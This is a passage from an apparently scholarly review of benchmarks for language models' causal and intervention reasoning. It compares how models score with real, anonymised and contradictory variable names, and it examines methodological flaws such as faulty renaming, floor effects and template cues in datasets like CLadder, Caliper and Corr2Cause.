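GPT-4-turbo's average stayed at 0.98 with letter names, and its scores ranged from 0.90 to 1.0. GPT-4's score fell from 1.0 to 0.82 for interventions on B in the confounding graph, but rose from 0.78 to 0.96 for interventions on A in the mediation graph. Its average fell only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92.

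Kasetty and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worse, but GPT-3.5's average over all 22 items was 0.63 with both the usual word and the invented one. Five of its eight scores fell and three rose, one of them from 0.36 to 1.0. The change of wording greatly affected which questions GPT-3.5 got right, though not how many. By the definition used here, that counts against it as much as a lower score would, because its answers should not depend on the wording.

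GPT-4-turbo's result makes it unlikely that a familiar word triggered the right answers. It does not show that the model already understood interventions, because the prompt explained the operation before the question, and a student who had never heard of causal graphs could also follow such an explanation. The model's training data also certainly covered interventions, so it may have recognised the concept under its new name.

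Every operation in the benchmark is a perfect intervention, so the test also can't show whether a model would keep the arrow in a case like the barometer with the reversed needle.

### Names that mean something

Using random strings as variable names rules out memorised facts, but people normally ask about things with familiar names. A model that can delete arrows between random strings might still be misled by what it knows about real variables. Kasetty and colleagues took names from the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a public collection of real variables whose causal direction is known, such as altitude and temperature. GPT models can recall most of these relations, so that knowledge could interfere with their reasoning.

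In April, they reversed some of the known relations, so a prompt might include the claim that temperature causes altitude. In the two-variable graph with B set, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.90 when the stated relation matched the real one and 0.57 when it was reversed. GPT-4 scored 1.0 and 0.97. The researchers concluded that facts from training could significantly reduce the models' accuracy.

By December, Kasetty and colleagues had reorganised the comparison around three sets of names:

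- random letters, about which the models have no knowledge
- Tübingen names chosen so that some of the real relations appear among the variables
- shuffled Tübingen names, with no known relation between any of them

They looked only at relations that a model might have memorised, under interventions meant to remove them. If a model relied on memory, it should do worse with the real pairs than with letters or shuffled names. For example, it would go on saying that altitude affects temperature even after someone had set the temperature. Each entry below gives the scores for letters, real pairs and shuffled names, in that order:

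| Graph, variable set and relation | GPT-4 | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, B set, A to B | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 0.80 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Confounding, C set, B to C | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Mediation, B set, A to C | 0.80 / 0.73 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.87 |
| Mediation, C set, A to C | 0.93 / 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.87 / 0.80 |

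This time Kasetty and colleagues found no evidence that GPT models were "relying purely on memorized causal relations". A model that answered only from memory would score zero with the real pairs wherever the intervention removed the relation, and none of these three models scored below 0.73. Memory may still have contributed to the answers, but it wasn't their only source. The use of letters had already ruled out that possibility for the main test.

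The April and December results can both be right because they concern different conflicts. In April, the described graph contradicted what the model had memorised. In December's two-variable items, the description matched the memorised fact that altitude affects temperature, and only the intervention conflicted with it. A model could be reluctant to accept an implausible causal arrow and still remove a plausible one when an intervention sets the variable it points to.

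### How much the comparison could detect

A partial influence of memory is much harder to exclude, mainly because each entry in the table is based on only 15 sets of names. If the true accuracy is around 0.8, chance alone will often produce a difference of 0.2 between two entries, and the difference must reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if a model got all 15 answers right with letters, it would have to miss five with the real pairs for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

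GPT-4-turbo's fall from 0.93 to 0.80 in the two-variable graph is a difference of two errors. It could be chance, or it could mean that memory determines about one answer in eight. A test would need roughly 140 sets of names for each entry to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 0.95 to 0.85.

The confounding row has a separate problem. B and C are the real pair, say altitude and temperature, and A is an unrelated variable such as age. The prompt states that age causes both altitude and temperature, with no arrow between the two. The remembered relation was never in the stated graph, so setting the temperature can't remove it. The row instead measures whether a model adds a relation from memory, but it uses the intervention under which this error is least likely, since even someone who believed that altitude affects temperature would answer no once an outside process had fixed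 the temperature.

Setting age instead gives memorised facts more opportunity to affect the answer. The intervention should change nothing in the graph, so if the model had memorised a relation between altitude and temperature, that relation would survive. In this case, GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 0.96 with letters as variable names to 0.62 with the real names, a drop of 0.34 that is hard to attribute to chance. Kasetty and colleagues had reported the same scores in April under the label "anti-commonsense", but the December selection of items excluded this case because the intervention does not remove anything.

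One explanation for the fall is that memorised facts influenced the answers. If GPT-4-turbo had always answered that altitude affects temperature after someone set age, and had got the other two relations right, it would have scored 0.67. But the published average covers all three relations, so the model may also have answered that age does not affect altitude. It probably did not misread the original graph very often, since it scored 0.96 with the same kind of names when someone set C, and those items also require reading the graph correctly.

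In the mediation graph with real names, the prompt says that altitude causes age and that age causes temperature. When someone sets the altitude, all three relations still hold, so every correct answer is yes. Remembering that altitude affects temperature can only help, because it also supports answering yes. Yet GPT-4-turbo fell from 0.98 to 0.69, so it denied relations that the prompt had stated or implied. If knowledge of the world caused these errors, it was presumably the knowledge that altitude does not affect anyone's age.

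For the same reason, shuffled names are not a neutral control. In the two-variable graph, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o did slightly worse with shuffled names than with real pairs, the opposite of what we would expect if they relied on memorised relations. The samples are too small to be sure the difference is real. But a model that has learned that two variables are unrelated may answer as if there were no arrow between them, and then lose the point for misreading the original graph. Only the letters avoid both this interference and the kind that real pairs cause.

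GPT-4, the older model, showed neither of GPT-4-turbo's large falls. It scored 1.0 with both letters and real names for the intervention on age in the confounding graph, and its score in the mediation graph rose from 0.78 to 1.0. So the cause of these falls was not common to all the GPT-4 models of the time, and there is even less reason to expect it in models two generations later. Finding the cause would require separate scores for each relation, along with the answers before and after the intervention.

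### Extensions and newer models

No one seems to have published results on the 22 items for models from 2025 or 2026. A rerun with letters would probably reveal little, since GPT-4-turbo was already close to a perfect score in 2024. Larger graphs with more than one path between two variables would be more informative.

The closest extension, *CausalLink* (Feng and Rudzicz, July 2025), places a model in an invented world of moving geometric shapes and has it choose an intervention, not just predict the result of a given one. Knowledge of the real world doesn't help, because the shapes follow causal rules generated for the test. Models began to handle two or three variables reliably at about 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o, which averaged 0.96 on the items with letters, fell below chance as the number of variables grew. Although the task is different, this is a reason not to assume that success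 on three variables carries over to systems with more variables. We can't infer from GPT-4o's failure how today's models would do.

Other recent tests have used newer models but asked different questions. *InterveneBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and ten other models on "intervention reasoning", which in that paper means designing studies of real social policies, with methods such as comparing regions before and after a reform. Clarke and colleagues gave a range of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, newly generated questions from CLadder, a benchmark that combines causal graphs with probabilities. Current reasoning models regularly scored over 90%, but removing the description of the graph barely lowered the scores of the leading models. A high score on CLadder therefore can't replace a rerun of items like the matched pair, where the right answer depends on the graph.

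Researchers have given more attention to the effect of meaningful names, using samples much larger than 15. In *Caliper*, for example, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the variable names in three existing benchmarks with placeholders.

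## Replacing or contradicting the meaning of the variables

If a question states everything needed to answer it, the names of the variables shouldn't affect the answer. A question about smoking, tar and cancer should have the same answer when the variables are renamed X₁, X₂ and X₃. Yu and Zhou require that anyone who reasons only from the stated causal model give the same answer before and after the names change. A language model whose answers change is relying at least partly on the names.

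Testers apply this idea in two ways. Anonymisation replaces the variables' names with letters, placeholders or invented words, so that the model has no memorised facts about them to use. Anti-commonsense items keep familiar words but put them in a causal structure that contradicts ordinary knowledge, so that answering from memory leads to errors.

### How large a gap memory would produce

The lexical gap is a model's accuracy with meaningful names minus its accuracy with anonymised ones. Suppose a model answers some items from memory, and the remembered answer is right on a share a of all items and wrong on a share c. Without the names, the model has to guess on both groups and gets half of each right. It loses a/2 and gains c/2, so:

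lexical gap = (a − c)/2

A gap of 8 points would therefore mean that memory was right on 16% more of the items than it was wrong on.

If the scores are well above chance, a gap of zero can show that the model doesn't need the names, which is more useful to someone with a new problem than knowing whether the model used them. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the names. Memory may have helped as often as it hurt, or the model may have recalled answers that it could also have worked out.

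### CLadder's three kinds of wording

Most research on renaming uses CLadder, a dataset that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. A program chooses a causal graph, a type of question and a set of probabilities, writes them out in English from templates, and calculates the yes-or-no answer from the formal model. The standard set has 10,112 questions, with about a third on each level of the ladder of causation.

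*From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* (Shrestha, Malberg and Groh, 2025) reproduces an intervention question about a chief executive whose decision influences both a manager and a director, either of whom can get an employee fired. The question is whether the manager's signature on a termination letter will make the firing less likely. Comparing all cases with and without a signature would mix the manager's influence with the director's, so the solver has to make the comparison separately for each decision by the chief executive and then average the results. The signature raises the chance of firing by 38 percentage points under one decision and 35 under the other. Any average of the two is positive, so the answer is no.

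CLadder has three kinds of wording:

- Commonsense items use variables and relations from the literature on causality, such as smoking and lung cancer.
- Anti-commonsense items replace one variable with an unrelated one, so that ear shape affects tar in the lungs.
- Nonsense items replace every variable with an invented word, so that "zory" affects "gwet".

In "commonsense" items, the variables and arrows match common sense, but the numbers may not. In one such item from Shrestha and colleagues, the probability of high infant mortality is 54% when the mother doesn't smoke and 31% when she does. A model that relied on medical knowledge would get the direction of that difference wrong. Memory can therefore hurt as well as help on these items, and the lexical gap measures only the net effect.

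The anti-commonsense items are also a milder test than their name implies. If a model has memorised that ear shape has no effect on the lungs, it will answer "no" whether the question is about an increase or a decrease, and be right about half the time. An item in which smoking prevents cancer is a harder test, because the memorised answer is the opposite of the correct one.

### From GPT-4 to reasoning models

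Jin and colleagues' results for GPT-4 are now of historical interest. GPT-4 scored 62.3% on commonsense items, 60.5% on anti-commonsense items and 63.1% on nonsense items. The scores hardly differ, but guessing would score 50%, so the commonsense score could have fallen by only about 12 points before reaching chance.

The same researchers wrote a prompt called CausalCoT, which leads a model through six steps, from writing down the causal graph and identifying the type of question to calculating the answer. It raised GPT-4's overall score from 62.0% to 70.4%. Most of the gain came from questions about observations, where accuracy rose by 20 points, compared with less than 5 points on questions about interventions.

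By 2025 the prompt had stopped helping. Shrestha and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 82.0% without CausalCoT and 79.6% with it. They tested 13 models on 1,000 commonsense questions and on new anti-commonsense and nonsense versions of the same questions, which GPT-4o wrote and the researchers checked by hand. The models could write out their reasoning before the final yes or no. These are some of the scores on intervention questions, in percent:

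| Model | Commonsense | Anti-commonsense | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.3 | 83.2 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 93.9 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.3 | 88.3 | 86.3 |
| o3-mini | 88.3 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.8 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Average of all 13 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 81.8 |

Each score is based on about 200 questions, so a difference of less than about six points for a single model could be due to chance. Llama 3.1 8B's fall of nearly 12 points is probably real. The larger models have little or no gap, and their scores are far enough above 50% that a large gap would have been visible.

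Vamosi and Forkert (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, found the same pattern on the full set of CLadder questions, which covers all three levels of the ladder. Qwen3-32B scored 85.0% on commonsense items, 84.7% on anti-commonsense items and 83.1% on nonsense items. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.6%, 79.4% and 77.2%. Vamosi and Forkert warned the models in the prompt that correct answers might contradict common sense, which probably helped on the anti-commonsense items.

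These results make it unlikely that remembered facts explain the larger models' scores on intervention questions, but they don't rule out shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues found that many of CLadder's intervention questions can be solved by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease". That rule doesn't use the variables' names, so it would work equally well for smoking, ear shape and zory.

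### Caliper

Yu and Zhou reached a much less favourable conclusion with Caliper, their method for renaming the variables in existing questions. CLadder records which words stand for which variable. Caliper replaces those words and their plurals with X₁, X₂ and so on, in order of appearance. It leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, including the numbers and causal verbs.

They applied it to 1,500 commonsense questions from CLadder, 500 from each level of the ladder. Five small models, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, answered all of them. Nine larger models, including Llama 4, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2, provided a comparison on intervention questions. The averages, in percent, were:

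| Models and questions | Original names | Placeholders | Lexical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, observation | 50.8 | 51.2 | −0.4 |
| Five small models, intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| Five small models, counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 | 2.7 |
| Nine larger models, intervention | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 |

The gap on intervention questions was positive for all five small models and for eight of the nine larger ones, the exception being Hermes 3 405B at −0.8. On CLadder's nonsense items, where the variable names were already meaningless, the five small models' average gap on intervention questions was very close to zero.

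Yu and Zhou concluded that models answering without worked examples show little evidence of structural causal reasoning once the familiar names are gone. They argue that renaming the variables leaves the causal problem unchanged, so a drop in scores must come from the loss of meaning. If renaming had made questions harder in general, scores on observation questions would have fallen too, and if the placeholders had caused the drop, scores on nonsense items would also have fallen.

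### Questions that the renaming broke

The claim that renaming leaves the problem unchanged is false for at least one example in Yu and Zhou's own appendix. The appendix gives three intervention questions that Qwen2.5-14B answered correctly with the original names and incorrectly with placeholders. Yu and Zhou chose these questions because they showed the largest drops in the model's confidence.

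One question is whether taking all assigned drugs increases the chance of freckles. Among patients not assigned a drug treatment, 18% take all their assigned drugs and 30% have freckles. Among patients assigned the treatment, 59% take all their assigned drugs and 29% have freckles. Assignment raises drug-taking by 41 percentage points and lowers the rate of freckles by one point. If assignment can affect freckles only through the drugs, the estimated effect of taking them is −0.01/0.41, or about −0.02, so the answer is no.

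In the renamed version, freckles are X₃ in the premise, but the question is about the chance of X₂, which stands for "treatment". A careful reader would therefore work out whether taking the drugs makes the treatment more likely. The premise gives a strong association between those two, yet the correct answer is still listed as "no". Qwen2.5-14B answered "yes" with 53% confidence. Unless the mistake is only in the printed version, that answer isn't evidence that the model failed to reason about freckles.

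In another example, the original question is whether drinking coffee makes an alarm more likely to ring. Caliper replaced "drinking" with X₂ but left "drink" unchanged. The premise still describes people who drink coffee, while the question has become "Will X₂ coffee increase the chance of ringing X₁?" The premise doesn't define X₂, though a reader can guess what it means.

The renaming damages the remaining example less. It is about whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol, and "having a sister" becomes "X₃ a sister" throughout. The grammar is odd, but the variables still match, and the method used for the freckles gives 0.05/(−0.40), or about −0.13, so the answer is again no. Yu and Zhou suggest that the model first answered confidently because it is implausible that having a sister affects cholesterol, not because of the probabilities. That is a reasonable explanation,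 although the question still contained the word "sister" when the model changed its answer.

Three examples chosen for their large effects can't show how common such faults are, but we can estimate how common they would have to be to explain the whole gap. If faulty renaming lowers average accuracy on a question from 61.8% to 50%, the level expected from guessing, that is a drop of 11.8 points, so nearly two-thirds of the questions would have to be faulty to produce a gap of 7.6 points. A smaller share would be enough if the models had previously got most of the faulty questions right, or if the renaming reversed the correct answer, as it may have done in the freckles example. Faulty renaming could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

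Yu and Zhou mention the occasional bad grammar as a limitation, but they don't mention the mismatched variable. They argue that grammar can't be the main cause of the gap because the gap is concentrated in certain question types and topics. The average gap was 21.3 points for questions about vaccines, 12.1 for smoking and −8.8 for water. They attribute the difference to stronger memorised beliefs about vaccines and smoking.

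That explanation doesn't fit the whole ranking. Penguins are near the top, with a gap of 18.5 points, though not all five models showed it. In CLadder's penguin story, the narrator's choice between the stairs and the elevator affects the penguins' mood and their chance of dying. Models are unlikely to have memorised anything about that. Checking each story's wording for faults would be a better way to choose between the two explanations.

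### Scores with no room to fall

A model that already performs at chance cannot get noticeably worse, whatever the tester removes. This floor effect undermines both comparisons that Yu and Zhou use to rule out other explanations.

On observation questions, the five small models averaged 50.8% accuracy with the original names and 51.2% with placeholders. CLadder's answers are balanced between yes and no, so both figures are about chance. Yu and Zhou call the lack of difference a "clean null" that rules out a general increase in difficulty, but making questions harder can't lower the accuracy of models that are already guessing.

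The nonsense items have the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" to every intervention question in that set, and Mistral-7B answered "yes" to 92% of them. A model that always answers "no" gets the same score whatever the variables are called. The other three models varied their answers more but still scored close to chance.

Even models that scored well above chance might not have revealed the faults described above. "Drinking" and "having" are hard to replace because they are forms of ordinary verbs that also appear elsewhere in the sentence, whereas Caliper can cleanly replace an invented noun such as "zory". A better check would be to rename the variables in a sample of the commonsense questions by hand and compare the resulting gap with the one that the automatic method produces.

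The intervention gap is also large relative to how far the small models scored above chance. They were 11.8 points above chance with the original names and 4.2 points above it with placeholders, a loss of almost two-thirds. However, these models could barely do the task even with the original names.

### Answering at once

Yu and Zhou had the models answer yes or no immediately, and scored them on the probabilities they gave those two words. A person who had to answer the freckles question without time to divide one difference by another would also fall back on whether the claim sounded plausible.

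Several models appear in both their study and that of Shrestha and colleagues, who allowed written reasoning. These are the scores of two of them on intervention questions, in percent:

| Model | Immediate answer, original names | Immediate answer, placeholders | Room to reason, original names | Room to reason, invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8 | 53.6 | 79.7 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 65.0 | 54.8 | 87.3 | 86.3 |

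When the models can reason before answering, the gap shrinks from 10.2 points to 1.0 for DeepSeek V3 but grows from 6.2 to 11.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, probably because Llama's accuracy is now higher and has more room to drop. Llama seems to depend on familiar names even when it can reason and a person has checked the renaming, while DeepSeek depends on them only when it has to answer at once.

About half of Yu and Zhou's intervention questions ask how to adjust for a confounder. Shrestha and colleagues left out this type because it requires no calculation, so the comparison isn't exact. On questions that ask only about the effect of an intervention, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's immediate answers fell from 71.2% to 57.2%. Its dependence on names therefore doesn't come from the choice of questions.

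Yu and Zhou tried three other prompts on the small models. One made the model list the arrows and write out the intervention before answering, which reduced the average gap from 7.0 to 3.8 points. Another gave five worked examples and reduced the gap to 1.4 points. In most cases the gap shrank because the models did worse with the original names, not because they did better with placeholders. Qwen2.5-14B was the exception. With worked examples it scored 72.2% on the renamed questions, compared with 64.0% on the original questions with the bare prompt. Its score on the renamed questions with the bare prompt had evidently understated how many of them it could solve.

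They also tried a four-step version of CausalCoT, but nearly half of the responses contained no usable yes-or-no answer. They limited each response to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words), so some models may have run out of space before answering.

DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had a lexical gap of 3.2 points on CLadder, less than half the average for the nine larger models. About a fifth of its outputs contained no valid answer, but Yu and Zhou report that the gap stayed positive whether they counted those outputs as wrong or left them out. A gap of 3.2 points is only 16 questions in 500, and in Shrestha and colleagues' test R1 did slightly better with invented words than with real ones. These results are not good evidence that R1 depended on the names. R1 is also nearly two years old.

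*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) gives another reason to distrust immediate answers. Ding and Zhang tested eight open-weight models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 80 anti-commonsense items from CLadder, which they describe as contradicting ordinary beliefs, for example by having smoking prevent lung cancer. The models' immediate answers were right between 35% and 53% of the time. Yet a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity at the same moment recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time. A wrong immediate answer therefore doesn't show that the information was missing, though the models may not have been able to use it.

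### When the names carry information the reasoner needs

Yu and Zhou found their largest gaps on CRASS and e-CARE, two multiple-choice tests separate from CLadder. With the original wording, the nine larger models averaged 91.6% on CRASS and 81.1% on e-CARE. After the renaming, they averaged 62.0% and 63.0%.

CRASS contains questions about what would have happened if something in an everyday situation had been different, and e-CARE contains questions about ordinary causes and effects. Neither test states a causal graph. Caliper replaced every noun in them. Suppose the original question is "A glass fell on a stone floor. What would have happened if the floor had been a mattress?" After renaming, it becomes "X₁ fell on X₂. What would have happened if X₂ had been X₃?" The renamed question can't be answered by reasoning, because the causal structure was in the meaning of the words that were replaced.

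Yu and Zhou also found that models changed more of their answers when an item had more nouns to replace. On e-CARE, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose from 21% for items with at most two replaced nouns to 37% for items with eight or more. They read this as a sign that models rely on memorised word associations, but we would also expect it if each missing noun made the question harder to answer.

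The same doubt applies to CLadder. The sample questions that Yu and Zhou print give probabilities but don't describe the graph. If the models received the questions in that form, they had to infer the arrows from the words, as a person would after reading that doctors assigned a treatment and patients then took the drugs. Renaming the variables would also remove that information. Answers can be required to stay the same after renaming only when the question states the whole structure, as it does in the benchmark of Kasetty and colleagues.

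Cai, Liu and Song (2024), in *Enhancing Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separately measured what the meaning of the variable names and the numerical data contributed. Their task was causal discovery, in which a model has to find the causal arrows between variables rather than predict the effect of an intervention. They used nine real datasets with known causal relations, on subjects such as family height, car fuel consumption and cement. In some prompts they replaced the variable names with invented words such as "bryoto" and "nienet", in some they left out the numbers, and in some they did both.

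Comparing the four conditions gives four scores, for how much the names add with and without the data, and how much the data add with and without the names. On the family-height dataset, adding the names raised the share of true arrows that GPT-4 Turbo found by 58 percentage points when it had the data and by 60 points when it didn't. Adding the data raised that share by 0 points when it had the names and by 2 points when it didn't.

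The averages over all nine datasets, calculated from the published results, show the same pattern. The score used here, F1, is 1 when a model finds every true arrow and adds no false ones:

| What GPT-4 Turbo received | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Names and data | 0.69 |
| Names only | 0.70 |
| Data only | 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.25 |

Cai and colleagues then kept the variable names but rearranged the data to fit a graph with the arrows reversed. In this anti-commonsense design, the data contradict common sense. GPT-4 Turbo still gave roughly the original graph. Its answers scored 0.67 against the original arrows and 0.23 against the reversed ones.

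This is strong evidence that GPT-4 Turbo inferred the arrows from the variables' names and made almost no use of the data. That may have been a reasonable strategy, because different graphs can produce exactly the same observations, as in the barometer example, and knowing what the variables mean can settle questions that the data leave open. A model would also struggle to do statistics on hundreds of rows of numbers in its prompt. All five models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, before models could routinely reason at length or run statistical software. The task gave the models no graph, so their failure to use the data is no evidence about whether they could follow arrows they were given.

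### Are unfamiliar names harder to read?

Performance could also drop after renaming because the model has trouble keeping track of the variables, which is a real weakness but a different one from answering from memory. "X₁" and "X₂" look alike, and the name "cdre" doesn't show whether it refers to an event, a substance or a person.

Shrestha and colleagues' three wordings offer a way to tell whether a model relies on remembered relations or has trouble reading unfamiliar words. Anti-commonsense items have familiar words but unfamiliar relations, while in nonsense items both are unfamiliar. If the model relies on remembered relations, most of its drop in performance should come between the commonsense and anti-commonsense items. If it has trouble reading the words, most of the drop should come between the anti-commonsense and nonsense items.

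Llama 3.1 8B fits the first description. Its score fell from 79.7% to 69.0% when the relations became strange, and only to 68.0% when the words also became meaningless. GPT-4o mini fits the second, falling from 85.3% to 83.2% and then to 77.7%. The average for all 13 models didn't fall until the words became meaningless, and then only by 2.4 points. With about 200 questions, GPT-4o mini's pattern could partly be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that every lexical gap measures memory.

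Evidence from outside causal reasoning suggests that implausible content makes sentences harder for models to process. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) compared plausible and implausible sentences of increasing grammatical complexity. At the second level of complexity, Claude, when it did not reason first, answered 88.4% of the easy questions correctly for plausible sentences and 81.8% for implausible ones. At the sixth level, reasoning raised its accuracy on easy questions by 48.9 points for implausible sentences but by only 13.7 for plausible ones. For Gemini and DeepSeek, however, reasoning helped more with plausible sentences.

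How the tester renames things also matters. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) replaced the names throughout a collection of documents with new ones that still made sense. People and cities got names that sounded like those of people and cities, so Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale. Related names changed together, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The collection has more than 6,000 linked documents, built from a database of facts, in two versions that differ only in their names. *SynthWorlds* appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

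The tasks were not causal. In one, six models, including GPT-5-mini and Kimi-K2-Thinking, had to combine facts from several documents to answer questions such as whom an actor's birthplace is named after. Without any documents, they scored about 20 out of 100 with the real names and almost zero with the invented ones, and this gap measures what they remembered.

The models then received ten documents, some relevant and some irrelevant. This time they did at least as well with the invented names as with the real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real names had interfered by triggering the recall of memorised facts that were not in the text. The result also shows that unfamiliar names don't necessarily make a text harder to read if they are consistent and sound natural.

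The gap remained when the models had to find the information themselves. In the other task, they moved from one page to another by clicking links, and those that could see only the links succeeded about 20 to 30 percentage points more often with the real names. Letting them read the pages reduced the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the version with real names, when GPT-5-mini could see only the links, its written reasoning in 48% of steps mentioned people or places it had not yet seen on any page. The share was 35% when it could read the pages.

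A causal test could borrow the reading condition, but not the whole method of renaming. Gu and colleagues deliberately kept general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors, but a causal tester may want to remove that kind of knowledge. If "smoking" became an invented habit and "cancer" an invented disease, a model could still guess that the habit causes the disease and not the other way round. Natural names make the question easier to read than letters do, but they also let the model rely more on memory, so a tester would need to try both.

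The most direct control is to ask questions that require reading but no causal inference. With each set of names, the tester could ask which arrows the description states, or which probability it gives for a particular group. Kasetty and colleagues do something similar when they ask about the original graph before the intervention. If renaming lowers accuracy by 8 points on both the reading questions and the intervention questions, poor reading could explain the whole lexical gap. If it lowers accuracy only on the intervention questions, the model has trouble using what it has read. Scores on both kinds of question need to be well away from chance, and accuracy on the reading questions should not be so close to 100% that small losses can't be detected.

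## Surface cues that give the answer away

Even after a tester renames the variables, a model can guess the answer from surface cues if most answers in the test are no, if one sentence pattern usually goes with yes, or if the text always mentions the cause first. It can also copy the answer from a training question that shares many of the same words. Testers have a standard check for each of these cues.

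### Answer imbalance and question templates

The simplest check is a majority baseline, the score of a model that always gives the most common answer. This baseline is very high on Corr2Cause, a dataset of more than 200,000 questions introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Each question describes variables named A, B, C and so on, lists which are correlated and which are independent, then makes a causal claim. The task is to determine whether the claim must be true. If A and B both correlate with C but are independent of each other, and there are no hidden variables, then A must directly affect C. If we know only that A correlates with B, neither direction follows. This requires inferring causes from observations, not predicting the effect of an intervention, but the meaningless names make surface cues easier to isolate.

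Most of the claims don't follow, so a model that always answered no would be right 84.8% of the time. GPT-4 was right 64.6% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore relied mainly on F1, which here is:

F1 = 2 × correct yes answers / (all yes answers + all true claims)

One version of GPT-3 always answered yes and scored 26.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, not far below GPT-4's 29.1. Always answering no scores 0.

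Scoring by F1 still rewards a model that relies on templates. Corr2Cause has six claim templates, one for each causal relation, and claims from some templates are true much more often than claims from others. The published scores for each relation imply that 121 of the 373 claims about a common effect were true (32%), compared with 28 of the 375 claims that one variable is a cause of another "but not a direct one" (7%). A rule that said yes to every claim about a common effect and no to every other claim would have an F1 of 33.8 without using the correlations.

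That would have beaten all 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested without extra training. The best of them, BART MNLI, scored 33.4, and it may have been doing something very similar. It found 35.4% of the true claims, exactly the share the rule would find, and its accuracy was 78.5%, against the rule's 78.9%.

Later models did far better than any of these rules. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, reported an F1 of 66.3 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 64.6 for DeepSeek-R1. Splitting the task into four prompts raised the scores to 83.8 and 79.8. Both the single prompt and the four prompts specified the causal discovery algorithm and outlined its steps. The results are good evidence that the models could carry out the procedure, but not that they would have chosen it themselves.

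### Changing the wording

A model that trains on a dataset can learn its cues much more thoroughly. After training on Corr2Cause, the best model in Jin and colleagues' study reached an F1 of 94.7. They then changed the test questions in two ways that left the correct answers the same. In one version they paraphrased the claims, so that "causes something else which causes" became "influences" followed by "through some mediator(s)". In the other they reversed the alphabet, turning A, B and C into Z, Y and X. These are the F1 scores of four of the trained models:

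| Model | Original questions | Paraphrased | Alphabet reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |

Jin and colleagues chose these changes after searching the dataset for phrases that predicted the answer. "A cause for" and "a direct one" were among the strongest predictors of a "no", as were some phrases with particular letters, such as "for D". The letters may also have revealed the direction of the arrows. The program that generated the graphs numbered the variables and drew arrows only from lower numbers to higher ones. If the letters followed the same order, a later letter never caused an earlier one, and reversing the alphabet would have made that cue misleading.

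These drops can't come from remembered facts, because there are no facts about A and C to remember. But a model trained on a single wording may have trouble with another, so a drop after paraphrasing doesn't always mean the model relied on a cue.

With the alphabet reversed, RoBERTa-Large MNLI answered yes to only 18% of the true claims about indirect causes in the "but not a direct one" template, although 83% of its yes answers there were right. With unfamiliar letters, it mostly gave the answer that usually went with the template.

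### Hiding part of the question

A partial-input baseline hides part of the input that the model needs and measures how far accuracy falls. For a question about an intervention, that part can be the graph or the intervention itself. If accuracy stays high without the graph, as Clarke and colleagues found for leading models on CLadder, the answers can't depend much on the graph. If the intervention is hidden, a model can still use relation retrieval, which scores 68% on the 22 items of Kasetty and colleagues, so 50% is not always the right score to compare against.

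COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, is an older test of everyday causes and effects. One question asks why a man broke his toe, and the choices are that he dropped a hammer on his foot or that he got a hole in his sock. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) reports that RoBERTa, a small language model of the time, scored 59.6% when it was trained and tested on the two choices without the event they were supposed to explain. It should have scored 50%, the score expected from guessing. Single words gave some of the answers away. When only one of the two choices contained "the", for example, that choice was wrong 61% of the time.

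*WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) contains questions closer to intervention prediction. Each comes with a paragraph about a process, such as erosion by the ocean, and asks whether a change would lead to a stated effect, its opposite or neither. BERT, a Google model from 2018, answered 73.8% of the questions correctly with the paragraph and 62.4% without it. Always giving the most common answer in the training data scored 30.7%.

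| Type of change | BERT with paragraph | BERT without paragraph | "More leads to more" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| To something in the paragraph | 79.7% | 60.3% | 76.3% |
| From outside the paragraph | 56.1% | 43.7% | 53.6% |
| Irrelevant, so no effect | 89.4% | 84.2% | 0.3% |

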